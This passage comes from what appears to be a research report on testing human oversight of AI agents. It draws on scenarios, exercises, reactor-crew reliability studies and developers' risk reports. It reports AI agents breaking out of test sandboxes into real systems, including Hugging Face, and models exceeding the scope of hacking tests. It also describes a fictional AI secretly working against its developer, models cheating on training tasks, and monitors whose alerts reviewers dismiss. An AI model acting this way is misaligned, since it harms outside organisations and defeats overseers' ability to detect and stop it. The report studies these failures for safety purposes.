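According to OpenAI, the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified this activity as unsafe. So the general weakness is real. The incident doesn't show whether a government institute will remain uninformed because of how a company defines deployment, which is a narrower question. Carlucci and colleagues found a related gap in developers' published frameworks, which don't make anyone responsible for assessing catastrophic risk from internal use.

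The incident may also fit the part of the story where OpenBrain's researchers sometimes notice bad behaviour and patch it, but can't tell whether they have fixed the underlying problem. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used Artifactory to communicate in unexpected ways. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage, and they later got out through a separate flaw. Somebody must have noticed the outage, but they may not have known that an agent caused it.

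*AI 2027* was least useful about how the agents would get out. Its most dangerous AI, Agent-4, secretly works against the company but doesn't try to escape, because it gains more by appearing obedient. OpenAI describes the real break-out as a by-product of agents trying to solve a test, with no plan against the company. *AI 2027* says that models sometimes cheat for a higher score, but in the story this leads to exaggerated research results, not a break-out. A team that relied on the story alone might have looked hard for hidden motives and never checked whether its test environment was secure.

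The agents' ability was less surprising. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested leading models could carry out such an attack. Barry wrote this after the event, when it was easier to see which evidence mattered. But if Barry is right, OpenAI had more reason to doubt its sandbox than it realised.

### Wrong dates and real weaknesses

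Scenarios have a mixed record of predicting when AI capabilities will arrive, but a scenario can get the date wrong and still be right about the weakness a capability will expose.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, first graded its predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the best score on one coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the story predicted 85%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and others covered test scores, revenue and company valuations. Because these predictions were about technology and business, the 65% is very weak evidence about supervisors.

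*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the figure to between 70% and 90% in August. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress, and AI experts' forecasts were also too slow. Even *AI 2027* was too cautious about revenue. Its fictional leading company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

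METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In the latest comparison, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. This doesn't contradict the 70–90% figure, which covers a broader set of predictions.

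A slower pace mainly changes when it is fair to score a claim. Take one dated April 2027, 24 months after publication:

at 90% of the predicted pace: 24 / 0.9 = 27 months, or the middle of 2027

at 70% of the predicted pace: 24 / 0.7 = 34 months, or early 2028

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts have moved further than that. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November, they both thought that a greater milestone, AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary, would probably arrive in 2027. A company that ties its precautions to such a date will have to keep rescheduling them, but it can check this month whether its reviewers are keeping up.

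### Fifty people and a rogue AI

RAND designed Robot Insurgency to find out what officials in a crisis would want to know and wish they had prepared. Each two-hour run has two meetings. When the first begins, an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second, a week later in the scenario, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

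Fifty people took part across the four runs in 2025. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 had a single government participant. The results therefore partly show how analysts think officials would behave.

The participants' preferred response depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they asked for ways to identify an agent's owner quickly and to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

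All four groups also wanted to shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything, but they didn't know whether the government had the power to do this. Private companies build and run most of these systems, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Participants proposed shutdown switches, possibly physical ones, but worried about security and civil rights if so many products contained them.

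Participants also wanted secure backup communication channels in case the attack had compromised the usual ones, and they did not know how to communicate with the AI agents or what the agents' goals were. By the second meeting, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They concluded that the government needed a plan before the crisis, including a way to find, track and shut down compromised systems.

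The Hugging Face incident was far smaller, but it raised two of the same questions nine months after RAND published its report. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and that it had been running a test. Hugging Face had needed an AI company to explain what had happened, as RAND's participants had feared the government would. The five-day delay was tolerable in this case, but in RAND's exercise the agents spread around the world in seven days.

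The exercise can't show how quickly officials would decide in practice, because the facilitator moves the clock forward a week whatever they do. The invented company could run a smaller, timed version. In it, a customer calls the on-call engineer to report an attack that seems to come from the company's servers. The engineer would have to find out whether the coding agent is responsible, who is allowed to halt it and who should tell the customer.

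RAND has run many more exercises of this kind. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a related exercise in which participants receive ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company may have lost control of a system.

### Claims that are hard to score

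The lessons from Intelligence Rising are broader. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that races between developers are destabilising and that companies' interests are difficult to align with those of their countries. These claims are plausible, but they include no dates or quantities, so almost any news about competition would appear to confirm them. A prediction that a developer will halve its testing time within a month of a rival's release, by contrast, could be proved wrong.

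Competition between AI companies has turned out to be close. The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that the top US company led by no more than two months, while the story had rivals three to nine months behind. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against them and asks the company's leaders to stop using it. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so OpenBrain continues at almost full speed with extra monitoring. Real leaders with an even smaller lead would feel at least as much pressure. This makes OpenBrain's choice more plausible, but it doesn't show that real leaders would do the same.

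The British scenarios contain even fewer predictions to score, because the Government Office for Science treats the safety of future AI as an uncertainty. The office developed its first set of scenarios for 2030 in 2023, published it in 2025 and replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), because AI capabilities, investment, adoption and geopolitics had changed so much. The first set went out of date quickly, but replacing it was more sensible than defending it. A company whose supplier releases a new model every few months would have to revise its own scenarios more often.

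Kokotajlo's 2021 story has the longest track record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland credit it with foreseeing chatbots, models that reason step by step and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also praises it highly but lists some errors. The story predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

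Propaganda is only loosely related to oversight, and one example is thin evidence. Still, the failed prediction suggests that it may be easier to foresee what a machine will be able to do than how people will use it. The blog's author also helped write *AI 2027*, so an outsider might have found more errors.

### Did anyone change a procedure?

There is no clear public example of an organisation changing how it supervises AI because of one of these scenarios or exercises. Smith and colleagues only describe plans and capabilities that the US government could develop. The Government Office for Science reports that its first scenarios were in regular demand across government, but a department can discuss a scenario without changing its rules.

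OpenAI is centralising its incident response and strengthening its monitoring, but it is doing so after a real attack. Most of these exercises are recent, and governments may have changed their crisis plans without announcing it, since they have good reasons to keep such changes secret. Even so, a company that holds an exercise should not assume that discussion alone will lead anyone to write the missing plan.

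### Criticisms and the authors' replies

Designers' assumptions can determine what participants learn. RAND decided in advance that a rogue AI was behind the attack and would not communicate, and participants, unsurprisingly, asked for better ways to understand a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues reply that games are useful when nobody knows which factors matter, and that people with different backgrounds will notice different ones. Their best defence is that participants also identified measures that would help no matter who was behind the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating compromised data centres, and these findings depend less on the designers' assumptions.

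Kokotajlo raised a similar problem in 2021. He observed that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events follow from what came before. For *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors explored other branches, wrote two endings that diverge at one decision and invited readers to write their own. This helps, although the same group wrote both endings, with one view of how fast AI would improve.

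The choice of participants can reinforce the designers' assumptions. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI joined one of Kokotajlo's role-playing exercises at a conference where many people already took the prospect of human-level AI very seriously. Such a group may play its roles well but is unlikely to question whether the plot makes sense.

A vivid story can also make one future seem more certain than its authors think it is. Readers who remember only the title of AI 2027 will remember that year, but when the scenario came out, its authors' median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035. They had written about something closer to the single most likely year, which they explained first in a footnote and later in the foreword. They also warn that their guesses become much less reliable after 2026, and compare predicting the strategy of a highly capable AI to predicting the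 moves of a much better chess player. They were specific anyway because it forced them to work out steps that a general discussion would skip, which is a good reason to write such a story.

Some claims are vague enough to fit whatever happens. AI 2027 said that companies would update their models "frequently", and one reader complained that it never defined the word. It also said that by late 2025 deployed AI systems would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. A footnote limited this to incidents that users had not encouraged. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible counterexample, but finds it unclear whether it counts, because users had prompted some of the behaviour. That description is fair, but it shows how an exception can make a claim difficult to disprove.

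The authors mainly reply that they publish their grades, including the bad ones. They admit that one passage they got right was already true when they wrote it. They also argue that one of their worst grades, for how much AI speeds up research, may have been too harsh, since they had overestimated the starting level more than the growth. But they are still grading their own predictions, and they have graded those about the technology far more carefully than those about oversight. An outsider could score a claim such as "staff will defer to the AI more as its record improves" much more easily if it were written as "by June 2027, at least half of sessions will run without manual approval".

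## Can predicted supervisor failures be tested before deployment?

A company can test many predictions about its own supervisors before launch. If an analysis suggests that the engineer will halt the agent too late, the company can stage the emergency on a test system and time the engineer's response. Pressure on supervisors and the slow erosion of oversight are harder to reproduce.

Tests are worthwhile because expert predictions about operators are only partly reliable. When researchers compared such predictions with how real nuclear reactor crews performed, the experts were fairly good at telling hard tasks from easy ones. But they disagreed widely about how often crews would fail, and they overlooked some of the reasons for failure.

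### Predicting how reactor crews would fail

In human reliability analysis, analysts estimate how likely operators are to fail at a defined task and identify why they might fail. They break the task into steps, judge the working conditions, such as the time available and the clarity of the instruments, and turn those judgements into a probability. In some methods, analysts start from a standard error rate and multiply it for each bad condition. For example, they might give the on-call engineer a 1% chance of misreading a clear alert and a 10% chance of misreading a confusing one. In other methods, analysts write stories about how operators could go wrong, much like STPA's loss scenarios, and experts estimate how likely each one is.

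NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) was the first major comparison of such predictions with how real crews performed. Thirteen teams produced 14 analyses of 15 tasks, using 13 methods or combinations of methods. Fourteen crews of licensed operators then faced the emergencies in a full-scale simulator in Norway, without knowing the scenarios in advance. The assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing the crews' results, and the laboratory staff analysed the crews without seeing the predictions.

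In one emergency, the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lost their water supply. The procedure told crews to start a backup form of cooling once the gauges on two of the three generators fell below 12%. But two gauges were stuck above 12%, so this condition could never be met. Seven of the ten crews with usable results started the backup cooling between 4 and 24 minutes after the generators had run dry. With working gauges, all ten crews started it in time.

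Two of the three successful crews had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which triggered a different instruction to start the backup cooling. The third had worked slowly at an earlier step, which happened to delay the deadline. A company that counted only passes and failures would have credited all three with noticing the faulty gauges in time.

The predictions had several weaknesses:

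- **Size:** For the same task, estimates typically differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest. Many were too optimistic about the hardest tasks.
- **Ranking:** Taken together, the estimates mostly followed the real order of difficulty, but many individual analyses got the order wrong.
- **Causes:** Analysts often considered how a crew would first diagnose the problem, but not the decisions it would make while following the procedure. Many also missed the effects of leadership and teamwork, and few allowed for differences between crews.
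- **Second chances:** Most teams assumed that a crew that had missed one deadline was likely to miss the next. All seven late crews started the cooling before the reactor core suffered damage.

No method was consistently better than the others. Analysts who looked for specific ways crews could fail gave richer explanations, which often matched what the crews did, but their probabilities were not necessarily more accurate. This is mildly encouraging for STPA and pre-mortems, which produce explanations rather than probabilities, although the study did not test either.

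The study could not measure low failure rates. When none of 14 crews failed a task, the true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.01% to 13%.

### Do analysts using the same method agree?

*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a second study, in which nine teams used four methods to predict how four crews would perform in a US reactor's training simulator. At least two teams applied each method. The researchers defined five tasks and collected data on four of them. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two.

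Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, apart from some confusion over which of the two hardest was harder. For most tasks, teams using the same method gave probabilities within about a factor of ten of each other. That spread is narrower than in the international study, but still wide. One team could put the risk of failure at 3% and another at 30%, and a manager would probably accept the first risk but redesign the job given the second.

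Teams could also agree on the probability of a failure but disagree about its cause. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) found that teams with similar probabilities had sometimes based them on different problems. The cause matters more to a company than the probability because it determines the remedy.

The US teams may have made better predictions because they could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers. But some analysts had also learned from the earlier study, which may also have helped. Interviews could mislead analysts, since teams drew different conclusions from what the trainers said.

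### What carries over to AI supervision

A company can reasonably use its analysts' ranking to decide what to test first, but it should not rely on their probabilities. It should also ask what supervisors have to notice and decide while following a procedure. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) reports that one of the crews' problems was conflict between a step's literal wording and its purpose. The on-call engineer could face such a conflict if the instructions say to halt the agent "when the monitor reports damage" and the monitor has stopped working.

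The accuracy of the predictions for reactor crews probably doesn't carry over to the invented reviewers. Reactor crews hold licences, work from detailed procedures and train twice a year for the emergency they know best, and analysts have studied their tasks for decades. The reviewers have no procedure for recognising the one dangerous command among 200, and the agent may behave differently after an update. The closest parallel is the emergency with the stuck gauges, because the crews had misleading readings and trained for a loss of water supply only every six years. Many analysts underestimated how difficult that task was.

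### From a prediction to a test

A useful test has a specific prediction and a pass mark, both written down beforehand. The company in the invented deployment could run these four tests on a copy of its live systems.

| Predicted failure | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer halts the agent too late | An agent starts deleting dummy records at an unannounced time | Minutes taken by each step, and whether the deletion stopped in time |
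| Reviewers approve dangerous commands | The company plants known dangerous commands in the queue | Dangerous commands rejected, and harmless ones rejected by mistake |
| Nobody notices a missing alert | The company withholds one monitoring report and delays another by an hour | Time until somebody asks where the report is |
| The next shift restarts the agent too early | The agent halts 20 minutes before a shift change | Whether it stays off until somebody has checked the backups |

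*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether supervisors detect a problem, how well and how quickly they intervene, how heavy their mental workload is, and whether they recover from the damage. None of this can be inferred from the presence of an approval button. Recovery is easy to forget because a drill feels finished once the agent has stopped, so the company should also have the team restore the deleted records.

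Suppose the company has fixed all three causes of delay in the earlier STPA example and now expects a halt after 11 minutes, against a limit of 20. Five halt drills take 9, 10, 11, 12 and 26 minutes. The average, 13.6 minutes, is within the limit, but customers would have lost their data in the 26-minute drill. The company should therefore count how many drills exceed the limit and find out what went wrong in the slow one.

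### Planting errors in the reviewers' queue

Before launch, the agent works on the copied systems for five shifts and sends the usual 400 requests per shift. The company adds four dangerous commands to each shift and blocks them from running even if a reviewer approves them. The reviewers catch 14 of the 20.

catch rate = 14 / 20 = 70%

With so few planted errors, chance could have changed this figure a lot. The 95% interval, a range of true catch rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 48% to 85%. If the company had set a pass mark of 80%, it could not tell whether the reviewers' true catch rate was below the mark or they had just been unlucky in this test. Planting more errors would narrow the range.

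| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval | Shifts needed at four per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 5 |
| 80 | 56 | 59% to 79% | 20 |
| 320 | 224 | 65% to 75% | 80 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many errors. With 80 errors, the whole interval lies just below the pass mark, so the company could conclude that its reviewers need help without using 320.

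The calculation assumes that every error is equally hard to catch, which is unlikely. The reviewers might have caught all ten obvious deletions and only four of ten subtle ones. The overall rate would still be 70%, but the company would have learned that its reviewers miss most subtle errors. The company should report results separately for each type of error and for each reviewer.

The company should also plant requests in which something is missing, such as a migration plan with no backup step. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People may not share this weakness, but the company can test whether its supervisors do. Litvak also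 acknowledges that the planted errors may not resemble those in real papers, and the company's planted commands could likewise differ from its agent's real mistakes.

Planting many errors makes the test quicker but less realistic. People are worse at spotting rare errors and, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), get worse the longer they watch. In this test, one request in 100 is dangerous. If the real rate is one in 10,000, the reviewers will probably catch less than 70% of dangerous requests after launch. The company could keep planting a few errors permanently, which would measure performance under real conditions and give reviewers a reason to stay alert.

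### How many errors do people catch?

Recent experiments suggest that 70% would be a good result. In Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts, testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%), with rates for individual tasks ranging from 8% to 75%. The catch rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses.

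The researchers also traced where people's checking broke down.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without going through all these stages. In most of the failures, people had checked the wrong thing, such as by rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. If a company responded to a low catch rate by requiring one more click, this might not help, because its reviewers may already be checking the work, but in the wrong way.

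Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the fault. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 on those where they missed it. The invented reviewers have 2.4 minutes per request. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a command is usually shorter than a program, but the company could repeat its test with half as many requests to see whether the catch rate rises.

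After participants saw their first-round results, the share of faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Feedback may have taught them to check better, but practice could also explain some of the increase, and one participant said they suspected a trap. Any extra vigilance may also be brief. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the evidence is weak, but testers should still avoid planting errors close together.

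In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. The second figure matters because someone who rejected everything would have blocked all seven.

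The result also depends on what counts as an error. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful, and 30 of the 34 people in this group approved it. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the other actions. Before its own test, the company should have someone who didn't write the planted commands confirm that they are dangerous.

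Another group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance that allowed, blocked or required approval for each kind of action. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action. Of their 140 rules, 114 required approval, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, the invented policy team should test its rules together with the people who will answer the prompts those rules produce.

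Companies also need to test improvements to the reviewers' screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of an agent that uses a computer. A new display helped people find errors faster, but it did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. A company that measured only speed and satisfaction would have judged the display a success. However, 12 people may be too few to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

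Evidence from naturally occurring errors is scarcer. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' recorded errors. These figures are not catch rates in the same sense, because other agents may have corrected an error before the person could see it, and nobody recorded the errors that everyone missed. Planted errors avoid the second problem, since the tester knows how many there are.

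### Failures that are hard to stage

An engineer's response to pressure is difficult to test because halting a copy of the agent inconveniences nobody. The company can add some pressure by having a manager phone during the drill to ask why a release is late. The engineer may still guess that it is a drill, so a good result is weak evidence that they would resist real pressure. A bad result should still worry the company a great deal.

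Erosion takes months, so a test before launch can only provide a baseline. But the company can stage some of the conditions in its scenarios. For example, it could send the reviewers 1,200 requests in one shift, or switch the agent off for a day and see whether they can do its work.

Reviewers' habits may also give an early warning between tests. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built attention checks into a tool that suggests code to students. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer looking at suggestions did better. These are only correlations, but viewing time is easy to record, and if it fell steadily, the company could plant another batch of errors.

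A comprehension audit could test whether the policy team still understands its own rules, which planted errors can't show. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors choose a piece of work and require the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. The proposal concerns AI research, and there is no evidence yet that it prevents accidents. The invented company could try a small version by picking ten exemptions at random and asking the policy team what each one lets the agent do.

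## What do AI developers do before release?

Leading AI developers test their models extensively before release, but they have published much less about testing the people who supervise those models. They look for hazards mainly by asking experts how a model could cause a catastrophe. There is no clear public example of a leading developer applying a pre-mortem or STPA to its own human oversight, and the main AI laws don't require either.

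### From workshops to written arguments

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI described their search for hazards. Their safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method.

Anthropic has since published far more of its reasoning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Each report must explain how Anthropic chose the threats it assessed. But the policy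 doesn't specify how to search for threats, so the experts could comply by using STPA or by having a short, informal discussion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists eight pathways by which a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, it could plant a flaw in the company's code or corrupt the training data of a later model. Anthropic divides its argument that the risk is low into numbered claims. This is an improvement on what Mylius found, because a critic can dispute one claim without disputing the whole report.

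One claim is that the eight pathways identified in the threat modelling cover the dangers that matter. The main support is that Anthropic's experts thought carefully and found no others, which is weak evidence that the list is complete. Comparing it with a second team's independent list would be a better check.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are built around thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. Each company tests its models against its thresholds and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Both publish test results with major releases. The thresholds can affect release decisions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability.

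Capability tests are becoming less informative. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A test of what a model can do also doesn't show whether an engineer would notice the model doing it. Both limits give developers reason to analyse the people and procedures around a model as well.

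"Before release" can also mislead, because companies often use their most capable models internally first. Anthropic's August report has a section on its review before internal deployment. But under the policy, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Outsiders may therefore learn about a hazard only after staff have worked with the model for weeks.

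### Where the supervisors appear

All eight of Anthropic's pathways begin with an action by the AI. People come into the argument later, as part of the system that would notice the action and stop it. For harm that Anthropic could reverse, the argument is roughly that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would happen in monitored settings, and the company would detect at least one and then act.

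An invented example shows how much this depends on the last step. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, monitoring applies to 16 of them, and the monitor has a 30% chance of catching each of those 16.

chance of at least one alert = 1 − 0.7^16 = 99.7%

If there is a one in four chance that the reviewer mistakes the first alert for a false alarm and dismisses all later ones for the same reason, the chance that anybody acts falls to about 75%, even though the monitor is as good as before. The argument is even weaker for harm that is permanent the first time it happens. In this example, the chance of an alert on any single attempt is 24% (0.8 × 0.3), and the alert would still have to arrive in time. Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately, and the invented coding agent would belong in that category because one deletion is enough to cause permanent harm.

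Anthropic checks its training environments, the practice tasks on which it rewards a model for success, because a flawed task can teach a model to cheat. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but human reviewers wrongly rejected some of the flags as false positives, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

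The reviewers also had too much to review. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the monitors flagged. In April the company stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. The invented company's reviewers have the same problem on a much smaller scale, and if their queue grew too long, the company could also pause new work while it fixed the process.

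### The tests that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while taking hacking tests in an outside partner's test environment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself, and that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

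Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model called Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

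The configuration error was at a boundary between two organisations, and the clinic workshops on blood-thinning drugs had also missed serious risks at this kind of boundary. An STPA analyst who listed "seal the test environment" as a control action would have to ask what happens if nobody does it, and who would find out. A pre-mortem might have raised the same question if someone from the partner had attended. These judgements are easy to make in hindsight, and a better analysis might not have prevented the incidents.

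Anthropic now asks partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to end any run that goes out of scope. These controls are sensible, but the company adopted them only after the accidents.

Anthropic also needed several searches to find out what had happened. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group in which the models had internet access. Staff found that group in August while assembling records for METR, the independent evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident in it, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic's supervisors had not known about a break-in by one of its models for about seven months. Preparing for an outside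 review helped reveal it before the reviewers had drawn any conclusions.

Another gap was that a safeguard did not cover everyone using the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off in contractors' exchanges for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this itself in the August report. Testing how well a filter recognises dangerous requests would not reveal such a gap, because a filter that performs perfectly in the test can still be switched off for some users.

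### What outside reviewers could check

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026, with different levels of access.

| Published | What METR examined | What it had access to | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Anthropic presented its evidence clearly on the whole, but some parts needed more analysis |
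| May | Risk from automated research, February report | The report and non-public materials | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| October | Risk of misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | METR published its conclusions without redactions |
| November | Risk from automated research, August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

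METR's May verdict, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, is the best evidence that these reviews can be critical. The verdict concerns the quality of the argument, so it doesn't show that the risk was high. The review also had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. Similarly, in March METR reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report.

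The October review was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it relatively lightweight and note that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Reviewers who have only a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't watch an engineer respond to an alert or count how many genuine alerts the staff dismissed.

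METR had much better access in November, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. So the public knows that an independent group broadly agreed with Anthropic about the risk and disagreed about the threshold, but can't examine much of the evidence behind either judgment.

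Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The company must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, asks for one. Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets that research threshold, so METR's disagreement about thresholds matters more. Other developers' internal controls have received less public scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside a company might operate outside its control.

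### What the rules require

| Rule | What it requires | How it treats human oversight | Particular method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system | Oversight can be one of the safeguards | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Supervisors must be able to understand, override and stop the system | No |
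| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers who sign it write risk scenarios and model how each serious risk could arise | Loss of control is one of the risks they must consider | No, but scenarios are compulsory |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | They must assess the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight | No |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act describes a risk management process that continues throughout a system's life. Providers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and test their systems against metrics defined in advance. Article 14 is unusually specific about human supervision, naming automation bias and requiring a way to interrupt the system, such as a stop button. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training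 and authority. STPA could produce good evidence that these requirements are met, but so could other methods.

The EU AI Act originally applied the rules for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and developers can use the voluntary code to show that they comply.

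The code comes closest to requiring one of the three methods. Its scenarios describe how a model could cause serious harm, so they resemble STPA's loss scenarios more than the four contrasting futures that scenario planners write. A developer could satisfy the code without asking what would happen to its reviewers if their workload tripled.

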